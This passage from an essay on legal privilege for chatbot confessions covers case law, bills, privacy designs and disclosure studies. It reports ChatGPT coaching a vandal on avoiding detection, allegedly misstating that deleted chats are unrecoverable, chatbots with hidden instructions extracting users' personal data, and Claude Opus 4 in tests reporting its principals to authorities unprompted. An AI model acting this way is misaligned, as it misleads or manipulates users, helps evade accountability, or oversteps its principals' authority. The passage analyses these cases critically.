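A supporter can reply that users don't know the risk yet, though that may be changing. More than a dozen major American law firms have published advice on keeping AI chats out of court, according to The Indian Express' *AI ruling prompts warnings from US lawyers*. If everyone becomes as cautious as Von, prosecutors will lose the confessions anyway, and people will lose the chatbots' advice too. But Schaefer's log contained a warning that messages can become evidence, and he still left 30 pages that police could read. Nobody has measured how many people the lack of a privilege deters. A survey comparing users who know the law with those who don't would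 be a good start.

The evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried defends privileges on a ground that does not depend on deterrence. He argues that a privilege protects a person's dignity by giving him a private place to think with someone he trusts. Conversations with a chatbot may well serve that purpose for a lonely person, but diaries and conversations with close friends serve it too, and the law grants no privilege to either.

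### Robbins's objections

Ira Robbins, the law professor whose work Judge Rakoff drew on in *Heppner*, thinks an AI privilege is wrong in principle. His *Against an AI Privilege* lists four things that recognised privileges share: a trusting human relationship, an enforceable duty on the listener to keep the secret, a protected purpose, and a public interest that outweighs the lost evidence. He thinks chatbots have none of them. A chatbot has no licence to lose, and OpenAI can rewrite its privacy promises. He writes that a program that can do an accountant's sums is still not an accountant, and that nobody has suggested a "calculator privilege".

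The first two points prove less than Robbins thinks. Spouses have a privilege although they need no professional license and face no disciplinary board if they repeat each other's secrets. A legislature could also impose a duty of confidentiality on chatbot companies in the statute that created the privilege. The lack of a duty today is a good reason for *judges* not to invent a privilege, since they can't easily write the regulations that would have to go with it.

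Robbins's point about purposes is harder to answer. The same conversation may include a recipe, a question about a rash and an admission that the user hit a cyclist. He doubts that a special "legal mode" or "therapy mode" would help, because people would use those modes for whatever they wanted to hide. He also fears that companies would pass sensitive material through a chatbot just to claim the privilege. Courts would have to sort only the chats that someone tried to use as evidence, but even one account can take a long time to sort, as the dispute over Kim's ChatGPT records suggests.

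He also argues that an AI privilege would mainly protect AI companies. That seems wrong when the user is suing, because the user could waive the privilege, but more plausible when the user is dead. The Supreme Court held in *Swidler & Berlin v. United States* (1998) that attorney-client privilege survives the client's death. If an AI privilege did too, the Tumbler Ridge families might have had to overcome the killer's privilege to find out what ChatGPT had told her, and OpenAI would have had a new reason to refuse to disclose it.

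### Wigmore's four conditions

Robbins's list describes the privileges that already exist. The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore proposed a test for whether a relationship *deserves* one, with four conditions:

1. The communication must originate in a confidence that nobody will disclose it.
2. That confidentiality must be essential to the relationship.
3. The community must think the relationship worth fostering carefully.
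4. Disclosure must do more harm to the relationship than good to the litigation.

Canadian courts use these conditions to decide individual cases. In *R. v. Gruenke* (1991), a woman had told a pastor and a counsellor at her church about her part in a killing. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the jury could hear what she had said because she had not expected the pastor and counsellor to keep it secret when she spoke.

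A confession to ChatGPT might meet the first condition. Many users expect privacy, and after *Chatrie* it is harder to call that expectation unreasonable just because a company holds the data. But the expectation is weaker if the company's terms state that it may give chats to the police, and weaker still if the chatbot has just told the user this.

The second condition fails for chatbots in general. Altman says hundreds of millions of people talk to ChatGPT every day, so the relationship evidently thrives without a privilege. The condition might hold for someone who uses a chatbot as a counsellor, because counselling, unlike asking for a recipe, depends on admissions. Even then, supporters would need the kind of evidence that existed for psychotherapy by the time of *Jaffee*.

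The third is a matter of opinion, and opinion is divided. The community isn't sure it wants people to use chatbots as therapists, so it is not yet fostering the practice carefully. State legislators introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Of those described below, one would treat chats like visits to a lawyer, and two would stop chatbots from presenting themselves as professionals. Quartz also cites a Stanford University study in which therapy chatbots stigmatised some mental health conditions.

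The fourth condition weighs heavily against protecting most confessions to serious crimes. A chat log gives the court the defendant's own words, timestamped and typed without police pressure, while one disclosure does little harm to a service with so many users. The balance is closer for a man who tells a counselling program that he has stolen from shops and wants to stop. His admission would do little to help a prosecutor, and the fear of disclosure might keep him from using the program.

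### Crimes in progress and people in danger

Even a broad AI privilege would need exceptions, and the obvious model is the crime-fraud exception to attorney-client privilege. Under this exception, a client loses the privilege for communications he uses to further a crime or fraud he is committing or planning. It applies even if the lawyer knows nothing of the plan, because it depends on the client's purpose. A client's confession to a crime he has already completed remains privileged.

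In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a judge may privately read disputed communications to decide whether the crime-fraud exception to privilege applies, if there is a factual basis for a good-faith belief that the communications may show that it does. Chat logs would suit this procedure well, since the judge could see exactly what the user asked for.

In *Purcell v. District Attorney* (1997), the highest court in Massachusetts held that the crime-fraud exception to attorney-client privilege applies only if the client sought the lawyer's help with the crime. Joseph Tyree, who had recently lost his job as the maintenance man at his Boston apartment building and faced eviction, had told a legal aid lawyer, Jeffrey Purcell, that he intended to burn the building down. Purcell warned the police, who found gasoline there, and prosecutors charged Tyree with attempted arson.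 Purcell was free to warn the police, but that didn't mean prosecutors could make him testify.

Federal courts disagree about whether the same is true of therapists. In *United States v. Hayes* (2000), a postal worker had told his therapists that he wanted to kill his supervisor. A federal appeals court accepted that therapists could give a warning but refused to let prosecutors use their testimony. An AI privilege with a danger exception would have to specify whether the exception only lets OpenAI warn the police about someone like Zhou or also lets prosecutors read his messages to a jury.

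One difficulty in applying the crime-fraud exception to chatbots is that people type all sorts of things to them, including questions asked out of curiosity, whereas they ask lawyers a few considered questions. Ja-Zion Robertson's question about shooting someone who stepped on his property "with hostile intent" could be a request for legal advice about self-defence. To use the exception, a prosecutor would have to show that he was already planning a crime when he typed it.

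Requests for help hiding a crime are easier cases, because concealing evidence is usually itself a crime. Schaefer's questions are borderline. Asking whether the police could trace the damage to him might be a request for legal advice or the start of a cover-up, depending on what he meant to do with the answer.

### Arizona's one-sentence bill

Arizona has come closest to creating an AI privilege. The Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026) would have added one sentence to state law, making a person's communication with an AI privileged if they would have been entitled to a privilege "had the person sought the advice from a human professional."

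Kolodin, a Republican and a practising lawyer, sponsored the bill with three other Republicans and a Democrat. He told a House committee that the legislature was too slow to regulate AI in detail and that courts could develop the law from there, as Sievers reported in *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can't keep pace* (2026). The committee approved it 6–0. The full House passed it 53–4 on 23 February, with three members not voting, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410* (2026). A Senate committee held the bill on 11 March without a vote, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as dead from 14 June.

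The bill might have covered much more than the legal, medical and similar advice it appears to be limited to, because Arizona's existing privileges also protect confessions to clergy. Almost anyone who confesses to a chatbot could say that he would otherwise have told a priest. Even without that argument, the bill might have covered Schaefer's question about his chances of arrest, since people ask lawyers such questions.

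The sentence also didn't define "artificial intelligence" or state any exceptions. A judge could reasonably have read in the exceptions to existing privileges, such as the one that denies privilege to someone who asks a lawyer for help with a fraud. Arizona's rule for behavioural health clients already excludes cases of "clear and imminent danger to self or others", and that exception would presumably have carried over too. But the bill didn't make anyone responsible for noticing the danger and deciding what to do, as a human therapist does.

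The bill doesn't name a holder either, though the user is the natural choice. In *AI Privilege*, the International Center for Law & Economics asks whether the company should also be able, or obliged, to assert the privilege for him. This would matter because a court can forbid OpenAI to tell a user that police have asked for his chats, and he can't object to a request he doesn't know about. The center also finds it hard to justify hiding chats from courts while the company can still mine them for advertising.

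A state privilege also would not apply in federal prosecutions, where courts use federal privilege law. An Arizona-style statute in California or New York would therefore not have bound the judges who tried Rinderknecht and Heppner. Such statutes might have helped indirectly if many states had passed them, because the Supreme Court relied on the states' agreement when it recognised the therapist's privilege. Roth and Wexler note that any federal trial judge could create an AI privilege without waiting for Congress, but support from one state House is weak evidence of agreement among the states.

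Some lawyers prefer a narrower protection. Robert Ward suggests protecting a chat where the AI acts as a third party "essential to" an already privileged communication, which is close to how Roth and Wexler interpret current law. The New York City Bar Association likewise stresses the facts of each case and long-standing common-law principles. Ward also cites a 2007 article by Matthew Werner that proposed a qualified privilege for search queries, though prosecutors still read search histories to juries.

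### Warrants and limits on companies

The People-First Chatbot Act, which Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced in Congress on 9 July 2026, takes a different approach. It would bar companies from giving police access to chat logs without a warrant, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that helped write the model for the bill. It would also require companies to get adults' consent before training on their messages and to let users delete their logs.

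A warrant rule of this kind would turn what is now mostly company policy into law. The user would have a right against unauthorised access until a judge found probable cause. The rule needs no crime-fraud exception, because a request for help with a murder is good evidence for a warrant and an innocent request usually isn't. It does need an emergency exception, which EPIC's summary doesn't mention. Without one, the rule might stop OpenAI from reporting someone like Zhou to the FBI.

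EPIC says regulators and individuals could sue over violations, but the right to sue would not by itself keep the messages out of a trial. The Stored Communications Act already has this weakness, since a defendant can't exclude messages merely because police violated the statute to get them.

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607, based on the same model, focuses on what companies do with the data. It would restrict the use of chat logs for advertising, training and profiling, and require companies to delete them within two years. According to the National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, legislators introduced the bill on 5 October and one Assembly committee approved it on 19 October. It then went to the Appropriations Committee, and neither house had passed it. California has already regulated companion chatbots, but Berenji points out in *California's companion-chatbot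 law may be creating discoverable records in family law cases* that the state's statute created no privilege for the data platforms keep.

Robbins favours limits like these over a privilege. He wants legislatures to restrict what companies collect and keep in sensitive settings such as crisis support, require independent audits, and allow only narrow disclosure under a judge's supervision. A two-year limit would protect someone who confessed years before coming under suspicion, but it wouldn't have helped Schaefer, whose chats were recent when police read them.

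Lawmakers could also restrict what *prosecutors* do with the data. Under federal law, prosecutors already can't use records from a drug or alcohol treatment programme against a patient unless the patient consents or a judge makes a special order. The judge must find, among other things, that the crime is extremely serious (the regulations give homicide, rape and armed robbery as examples), that the records are likely to be of substantial value and that other ways of getting the information won't work. A similar rule for chatbots would let people discuss their drug use or an old theft with little fear of prosecution, but it wouldn't protect murderers.

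### What would have changed in the leading cases

The table applies four possible rules to the best-known cases, assuming that each rule covered the defendant's account and bound the court that tried him. The general privilege includes the usual exceptions for crime and danger. No court has applied any of these rules to a chatbot, so the entries are guesses.

| | General privilege | Privilege for legal or therapeutic use | Warrant rule | Limits like those on drug-treatment records |
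|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaefer | Admissions protected, unless he waived the privilege by handing over his phone | Questions about arrest probably protected, with the same doubt about waiver | No change, because he consented | Excluded unless he consented, since the crime was property damage |
| Rinderknecht | Image prompts protected; cigarette question disputed | Image prompts admitted; cigarette question disputed | No change, because agents had warrants | Probably admitted, because the fire endangered lives |
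| Abugharbieh | Garbage-bag question admitted if prosecutors could show he was planning a crime | Most questions admitted; the one about keeping a gun legally might be protected | No change if police had a warrant | Probably admitted, because the charge is murder |
| Zhou | OpenAI could warn police; use in court would depend on the danger exception | The same, if his chats counted as counselling | OpenAI could warn police only under an emergency exception | Probably admitted, because he threatened a life |
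| Heppner | Protected | Probably protected, since he was preparing his defence | No change, because agents had a warrant | Probably excluded, because the crime was fraud |

Under an AI privilege, protection for Rinderknecht's cigarette question would depend on why he asked it. If he sincerely wanted to know whether a careless smoker is at fault, he was seeking legal advice about something that had already happened. If prosecutors are right that he typed it for a screen recording he meant to show investigators, he never intended it to be confidential. The judge would have to decide whether the question was a ruse before deciding whether the jury could see it.

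An AI privilege would have changed few of these outcomes. Prosecutors convicted Rinderknecht mostly on evidence of where he was, and Heppner's false paperwork existed long before his chats. Police could probably still have used the anonymous messages they found after OpenAI reported Zhou. In *United States v. Squillacote* (2000), a federal appeals court held that a breach of therapist-patient privilege doesn't make other evidence agents find as a result inadmissible. Schaefer had the most to gain from a privilege, but he might have given it up when he told police his password.

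On this evidence, a general privilege would be a mistake. It would protect many people who would have spoken freely without it, and the courts would lose most in cases like Schaefer's, where the chat is a clear and reliable account of the crime. A statutory warrant requirement is easier to defend because it would hinder investigators little. Limits on prosecutors' use of chats look most promising for services that offer counselling and accept a legal duty to keep secrets, since their purpose is clear from the start. But none of the five defendants is known to have used such a service, and a rule limited to these services would not have covered any of the defendants' chats.

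## Can a service that invites confessions keep them secret?

A rule protecting only counselling services that have a duty of secrecy would be of little use if those services couldn't keep secrets. Many companies already invite people to confide in their products. Whether those confidences stay private depends on what the company stores and who can order it to hand over the records. Most people know little about either when they start typing.

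### Do people tell machines more?

The best-known experiment on this question, *It's Only a Computer* (2014) by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, predates ChatGPT. Participants talked to an animated interviewer on a screen, which asked about topics such as their sleep and responded with nods and sympathetic phrases. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer and others that a person in another room did. In each group, a computer actually ran some of the interviews and a person ran the rest. The team recruited 239 people and kept 154, after dropping some for reasons that included giving the wrong answer when asked who had been in control.

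People who thought they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged, scoring 16.5 on average against 18.6 for the others. They also tried less hard to look good. Who was really in control made no difference to either result. The paper gives an effect of 0.75 standard deviations for fear of judgment, but its averages and test statistics imply about 0.39, which is modest. The researchers measured how people said they felt, not how much they revealed. A journal article by the same team, which Hatmaker describes in *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*, also started from 239 recruits, so it probably isn't independent confirmation.

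One participant in the experiment complained about the people listening in, saying, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." That is awkward for services like ChatGPT, because OpenAI's reviewers may read conversations that its software flags. The experiment suggests that people open up when they believe nobody is watching, whether or not that is true.

Newer studies disagree about whether people would rather confide in a machine. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Participants did not have to reveal anything real. Those who imagined a doctor in the room were 0.59 standard deviations more willing to disclose private information than those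 who read the same conversation with a chatbot. Those who imagined a doctor typing through a computer were not significantly more willing than the chatbot group, but many of them seem to have thought the doctor was a machine as well.

Embarrassment may explain some of the disagreement. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes three experiments by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang. In one, 965 people imagined explaining a problem such as credit card debt to an adviser. Most preferred a human when the cause was something like medical bills, but not when it was frivolous spending. In another, people described an embarrassing problem of their own, and the researchers paid them more for disclosing more. They justified their behaviour 33 percent of the time to a human and 15 percent to an AI.

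That last result matters for criminal evidence because a justification can help a defendant. In "I hit him because he came at me", for example, the reason suggests self-defence. If people leave out such justifications when they write to a machine, a chat log may make them look guiltier than the same story told to a friend.

A chatbot can also get people to reveal personal information by asking for it. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, most of which had hidden instructions to collect personal data. More than 90 percent of the people who used one of those bots disclosed personal data, compared with 24 percent of people who saw a voluntary form. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) reports that people revealed up to 12.5 times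 more.

The bots that asked bluntly collected the most personal data, but people found them intrusive and were more likely to lie to them. Bots with a supportive, give-and-take style collected less, but people trusted them as much as an ordinary chatbot and were just as unlikely to report lying to them. Most of the data was mundane, such as age, hobbies and country, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot could get someone to confess to a crime.

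In an experiment reported in *Tailored to you* (2026), letting a chatbot remember its users also led them to share more opinions and personal experiences. A chatbot's memory is a stored record, so the same feature may give investigators more to ask for.

Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports an experiment in which people told a chatbot more when they thought it was a person. This doesn't fit the idea that people open up to chatbots because a machine can't judge them. Still, in DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026), 32 percent of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had withheld from a friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. DuckDuckGo has an interest in this result because it offers a private chatbot service, and PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* (2026) notes that the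 company did not weight the answers of its 1,944 respondents.

### What users think happens to their messages

In October 2025 Kolmogorov Law, a California law firm, polled 1,000 adults who had used chatbots. Southern Maryland Chronicle's *A new survey highlights risks of using AI for legal advice* (2025) reports that half didn't know their conversations could be subpoenaed, and that 56 percent had asked a chatbot for legal advice. KVIA's *The ChatGPT subpoena revolution* adds that 67 percent thought their chats should be privileged, and treats this as a misconception. But a person can know that his chats aren't privileged and still think they should be. A law firm also has an interest in warning people away from chatbots.

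In interviews for *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), 7 of 21 people who used general chatbots for their mental health thought that health privacy rules such as HIPAA covered the conversations. Seventeen had only a vague idea of how the company might store or use what they typed.

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) found that people who knew more about companies' data practices were not reliably more worried or more cautious. One participant used Claude for almost everything to do with mental health because of Anthropic's data protections. Those protections may affect what Anthropic does with the messages, but they would not stop a warrant. Chatbots do little to correct such impressions. According to IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, only Gemini prominently warned users in its interface not to enter confidential information.

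### Children who tell a chatbot about abuse

Some people who confide in chatbots are victims. For *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (2026), Cubitt, Logos and colleagues surveyed 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 in March and April 2026. About 15 percent said that, before they turned 18, an adult had approached them online for sexual talk or images, or someone had shared sexual images of them without their consent.

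Of the 188 victims who had told anyone, 65.7 percent told a friend, 43.3 percent a parent, 18.7 percent an AI such as ChatGPT, and 13.2 percent an authority such as a teacher or the police. These figures contradict InDaily's *Child abuse reported to AI chat bots before SA parents* (2026), which claimed that young people were telling chatbots about abuse more than their parents. It is also uncertain whether more victims told an AI than an authority, because the margins of error overlap.

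It is also unclear how many victims told only a chatbot. Cubitt and colleagues report that 35.4 percent of victims told no human, but in their conclusion they put the share at more than two in five. The lower figure would mean that about 1 percent of victims told an AI and nobody else. They also say that fewer than one in five of those who told an AI told a person too, which would put the share who told only an AI nearer 10 percent.

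Children who tell a chatbot that they are being abused are in danger if the disclosure stays secret. A teacher who learns that an adult is abusing a pupil usually has a legal duty to report it, but a general-purpose chatbot does not. Companion apps may not direct a child to help either. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, questioned Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, and found that most of them failed to refer users who talked about suicide or self-harm to support services. A service that promised everyone absolute secrecy would therefore badly fail some of its users.

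### Therapy apps and companions

Therapy apps usually promise confidentiality, and American regulators can punish a company that breaks its promise. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission made BetterHelp, which connects people with human therapists online, pay $7.8 million for sharing users' health information with advertisers after promising to keep it private. But a company normally doesn't break its promise by obeying a search warrant, because privacy policies generally allow disclosures that the law requires. Police can serve a warrant on the app's owner, and in a divorce or custody case the other side can demand the chats from the user.

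Companion apps offer friendship or romance, not treatment, so no existing privilege naturally fits them. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with Sarai, a companion on the app Replika. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied, "I'm impressed". An English court heard the messages before sentencing him to nine years in 2023.

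### Would a clinician's supervision help?

*Jaffee* protected conversations with licensed psychotherapists. Two later cases, neither involving software, show that federal courts have not treated the boundary consistently. In *Oleszko v. State Compensation Insurance Fund* (2001), the Ninth Circuit extended the privilege to unlicensed counsellors in an employee assistance programme. In *United States v. Schwensow* (1998), the Seventh Circuit refused to extend it to volunteers at an Alcoholics Anonymous office, who were not acting as therapists.

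A patient would have the best claim to privilege for his chats with a therapy bot if his own therapist assigned it between sessions, told him she would read his answers, and used them in his treatment. The chat would then be much like a worksheet he had filled in for her. California's statute might help, since it covers a patient's disclosures to others when they are reasonably necessary to consult the therapist.

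The claim to privilege is much weaker if the company employs a psychologist only to design the program or check a sample of conversations, because she has no professional relationship with the user. Showing an old ChatGPT log to a therapist doesn't make it privileged either, just as Heppner's reports didn't become privileged when he gave them to his lawyers.

Supervision by a therapist may make the chats privileged, but it also brings duties. A therapist who reads a threat in the log may have to protect the intended victim, so threats of future violence are less secret than the user might expect. Some states also restrict supervised chatbots. An Illinois law passed in August 2025 forbids therapists to let AI conduct therapeutic communication with clients, which rules out the design with the best claim to privilege.

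Federal law offers stronger protection in a few narrow settings. Limits on using patients' records to prosecute them could apply to a bot run by a drug-treatment programme. A certificate of confidentiality, which the National Institutes of Health issues for health research, makes identifiable information about participants immune from legal process and generally inadmissible without their consent. Volunteers testing a counselling bot in a study with such a certificate could therefore have far more protection than customers of the finished product.

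### Confession booths and hotlines

Religious chatbots vary in what they appear to offer. In 2024 a Catholic chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, installed an AI avatar of Jesus in a confessional booth but warned visitors not to disclose personal information. The same year Catholic Answers, an American group, launched a chatbot called "Father Justin", then dropped the priestly title within days after users reported that it had offered them absolution.

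A Catholic priest must keep a confession secret even if a court orders him to reveal it, though the clergy privilege usually prevents such an order. Neither rule obviously covers a software company. Police could serve a warrant on the company that hosts the chats without involving a priest. A parish could argue for the privilege if its bot only passed messages to a priest, but most users of a religious app have no particular priest in mind.

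Employers, universities and charities also use chatbots to collect reports of misconduct or to interview people who want help. These institutions often promise confidentiality, but they decide who reads the reports. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), attorney-client privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers so that the company can get legal advice. The privilege belongs to the company, not the employee, so if an employee admits to a compliance bot that he took bribes, the company can waive the privilege and give the chat to prosecutors.

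Confessing to a law firm's own intake bot is safer. Attorney-client privilege generally covers a person's first approach to a lawyer, even if the lawyer turns the case down, and the bot does the work of the lawyer's receptionist. A police-run bot offers no secrecy from the police.

Even a sincere promise of secrecy may fail. Researchers working for Boston College recorded interviews with former paramilitaries in Northern Ireland and promised to keep the tapes secret until the speakers died. Some speakers described crimes, and police in Northern Ireland sought the tapes through the American government. In 2012 a federal appeals court refused to block the subpoenas. The judge at the 2019 trial of Ivor Bell, a former republican, excluded the tapes as unreliable, but they had long since stopped being secret.

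### How a company can hold less

A company can't hand over data it doesn't have. When a federal grand jury subpoenaed the encrypted messaging service Signal in 2016, Signal could supply only the dates an account was created and last connected. A chatbot is harder to build that way because the model has to read a message to answer it.

The simplest approach is for the company to delete each conversation within hours or days instead of keeping it for months. Investigators with a warrant can still obtain whatever remains, and a preservation request can halt deletion. The company can scan messages as they arrive, but it loses the history its reviewers would use to judge whether a threat was a passing outburst or part of a pattern.

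A second approach is to run the model on the user's own phone or laptop, so the messages never go to a company. Police can still seize the device and read them, although Blaze Media (2026) calls such conversations "truly private". The hardware also limits the size of the model.

A company can instead encrypt saved conversations with a key that only the user holds. The user's device encrypts the conversation before the company stores it and decrypts it when the user returns. Proton, a Swiss company, markets its assistant Lumo as "zero-access encrypted". But the server still has access to each message while the model is answering it, so a court might order the company to start recording. In 2021 Swiss authorities made Proton log the internet address of a French climate activist who used its email service, although it didn't normally keep such logs.

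Secure hardware is meant to close that gap. The user's device requests a signed description of the server's software and checks it against a published list. If they match, the device encrypts the message so that only a sealed part of the server's chip can open it. The model answers inside that sealed area, which then erases the message. Apple has used this kind of design since 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. If the company secretly installed software that kept copies, the description would change and users' devices should refuse to connect. However, researchers showed in 2025 that an attacker with physical access to a server could defeat several widely used secure chips.

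DuckDuckGo's duck.ai hides the user's identity from the company that runs the model, but that company still receives what the user writes. Someone who describes damaging 17 cars in a particular car park is fairly easy to find even if he doesn't give his name.

| Design | What a warrant could still reach | What the provider can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Short retention | Recent chats, account details and copies on the user's device | Review old messages or follow a pattern over months |
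| Model on the user's device | The device, its backups and any screenshots | See messages, ban the user or report a threat |
| Saved chats encrypted with the user's key | Account details, unreadable files and the user's device; possibly new messages | Search or review saved chats |
| Secure hardware | Account details and the user's device | Let its staff read a conversation, even in an emergency |

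All four designs make the suspect's own device more important, and often his password too. American courts disagree about whether police can make him reveal it. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled in *Commonwealth v. Davis* (2019) that the Fifth Amendment prevents this, but New Jersey's allowed it in *State v. Andrews* (2020). In England, refusing a lawful demand for an encryption key is a crime, usually punishable by up to two years in prison.

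### The cost to threat detection

These designs would have made little difference to Schaefer, who unlocked his phone for the police, but they would have greatly affected Darren Zhou's former girlfriend. OpenAI could report Zhou because it could read his messages. If he had typed the same threats to a model running on his laptop, nobody else would have known.

The designs hamper some kinds of investigation much more than others. Police who already have a suspect can get a warrant for his phone, but a company that can't read its records can't tell them who typed a particular phrase. It also can't spot a dangerous user whom nobody yet suspects. People who fear mass searches will see preventing them as the purpose of these designs, but it is hard to do that without also preventing the company from spotting dangerous users.

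Experience with messaging services suggests that keeping conversations secret makes abuse harder to detect. Meta began encrypting Messenger conversations by default in December 2023, and in 2024 it reported about 7 million fewer incidents of suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Meta could no longer see as much of the abuse, so the drop doesn't mean there was less of it.

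A chatbot can keep some safeguards without people reading its conversations. Software inside the secure hardware or on the user's phone could detect a threat and refuse to help, or show a suicidal user a crisis line number. This might be enough for a user who wants help, but it would not warn an intended victim.

The software could also send the worst messages to a human reviewer. But then the company has built a way to read some conversations, and a government can demand that it widen the criteria. Critics raised this objection in 2021, when Apple proposed checking photographs on iPhones for known images of child abuse before users uploaded them to its servers. Apple abandoned the plan the following year. A narrow exception for threats to life may still be worth having, but a service with one shouldn't tell users that nobody can read what they write.

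### When deleting a chat is a crime

A company may generally follow a deletion schedule adopted for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or protecting users' privacy, but it must suspend the schedule when the law requires it to preserve particular records. Under a federal statute passed in 2002, anyone who destroys a record intending to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years, even if the investigation hasn't started. A manager who erases a user's chats because he expects the FBI to ask for them could be guilty of this crime.

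The statute applies to users too. Khairullozhon Matanov, a friend of the Boston Marathon bombers, deleted files and cleared his browser history in the days after the 2013 attack. Nobody accused him of taking part in the bombing, but he pleaded guilty to obstructing the investigation and making false statements, and received 30 months in prison. A person whose app has always erased his chats every night faces much less legal risk than one who starts deleting them after a detective calls.

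## What should a chatbot say to someone who confesses?

Once the police are interested in a confession, the person who typed it can't lawfully erase it. The chatbot's reply still matters, because it may lead him to call an ambulance, find a lawyer, hide evidence or keep typing.

### What ChatGPT told Schaefer

The police report on Ryan Schaefer's vandalism quoted many of his messages but summarized ChatGPT's replies as "tips about the potential outcome of getting caught". The Smoking Gun, a website that publishes police and court documents, revealed the replies on 24 September 2026. *Chat GPT gives tips on how to get away with college vandalism* (Mark, 2026) reposted the opening of the website's article, which calls ChatGPT a "digital accomplice after the fact".

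When Schaefer said he had broken the glass of random vehicles, ChatGPT first told him that this wasn't just "party chaos" but serious, according to Tech Times UK. It then said, "Since you've already done it, what matters now is damage control". It told him to stay away from the scene and not to brag, because "Texts, snaps, or stories = evidence." If the police knocked, it said, he didn't have to explain himself and shouldn't "admit anything if asked". Hayes (2026), in *A Vandal Asked ChatGPT for Help with Damage Control*, adds that ChatGPT told him not to talk to the authorities without a lawyer.

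Schaefer insisted the police had no proof. ChatGPT replied that surveillance footage or loose talk could still identify him, but that he might escape detection if nobody recognised him and no clear video existed. It told him to keep to his normal routine and stop discussing the damage in person and online, since "Every message is proof if someone grabs it." When he wrote that he was home eating mozzarella sticks, it encouraged him to enjoy them and added, "the less noise you make, the better your odds of staying out of trouble."

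It's less certain that ChatGPT also told him to call 911. The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility* reports, citing police documents, that it did so after his messages became increasingly aggressive. Hayes's summary of the transcript doesn't mention this, and the AZB article misidentifies Schaefer's university.

A defence lawyer would have given Schaefer some of the same advice, since lawyers routinely tell clients to stay silent and keep off social media. But that conversation would have been privileged, and the lawyer might well have suggested paying for the damage. In the replies that Tech Times UK and Hayes quote, ChatGPT mainly advised Schaefer on how to avoid being connected to the cars, and it never suggested making amends to their owners.

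ChatGPT told Schaefer to be careful with texts, Snapchat and gossip, but as Hayes points out, it didn't warn him that the conversation itself could be a problem. That was the warning he needed most, and its absence makes his case weaker evidence that people ignore warnings than it first seems. He could have worked out that "every message" included the one he was typing, but he was drunk, it was about four in the morning, and ChatGPT kept answering.

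### What ChatGPT allegedly said about deleted chats

James Gates of North Carolina sued OpenAI in San Francisco in 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his wife, Cheryl, plan to poison him. According to Quinn's *Man Says ChatGPT Helped Wife Hatch Plot to Poison Him*, the chatbot allegedly coached her on destroying digital evidence and claimed that nobody could recover deleted conversations, even with a subpoena. In the lawsuit, Gates calls that claim a "patently false representation" of OpenAI's data practices.

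Prosecutors charged Cheryl Gates with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case the following April, citing insufficient evidence, Mint reports. No court has found that she tried to poison anyone. She told ChatGPT that she was afraid her husband might poison her. In a screenshot from the complaint, she appears to ask whether oleander, a poisonous plant, would show up in an autopsy, and ChatGPT replies that she is asking "for exactly the right reason". James Gates says he found a note in her handwriting that listed substances and dosage plans, with the instructions "clear all convos" and "log out of chat GPT" at the top.

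If ChatGPT did say that deleted chats were unrecoverable, it was wrong. OpenAI can take up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat. The preservation order that Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*, issued in May 2025 was also still in force when Cheryl Gates moved out that August, so it probably covered some of the chats in dispute. (OpenAI's insistence on a warrant for the content of a chat has nothing to do with whether the chat still exists.)

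A language model has no reliable information about which chats its provider has kept, because its training data was collected before its release and a judge can change the retention rules at short notice. It should say that the company may still have the chat and that deleting evidence can be a crime. A false assurance may encourage a guilty user to say more, or lead an innocent one to delete messages that would have cleared her.

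### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, gives more guidance on planned crimes than on past ones. Its 2025 editions forbid the model to help with illegal activity. If a user says he is planning a violent crime, the model can express concern and try to talk him out of it. But it shouldn't contact the authorities, or threaten to, unless the user tells it to, because it lacks the context to judge whether that would be safe or justified. It should also try to prevent imminent physical harm. On legal questions, it should give useful information, keep disclaimers short and suggest a professional where appropriate.

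Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgement. It asks Claude to volunteer information the user would want and avoid creating false impressions, while weighing harm to other people. When someone's life is at risk, Claude must always refer the user to emergency services, even if the business that deployed it has limited it to other subjects. The constitution also asks Claude, for now, to basically rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. Anthropic had seen such reporting in tests in 2025, when Claude Opus 4, given access to email and told to act boldly, sometimes wrote to the authorities about apparent fraud by the people it was working for.

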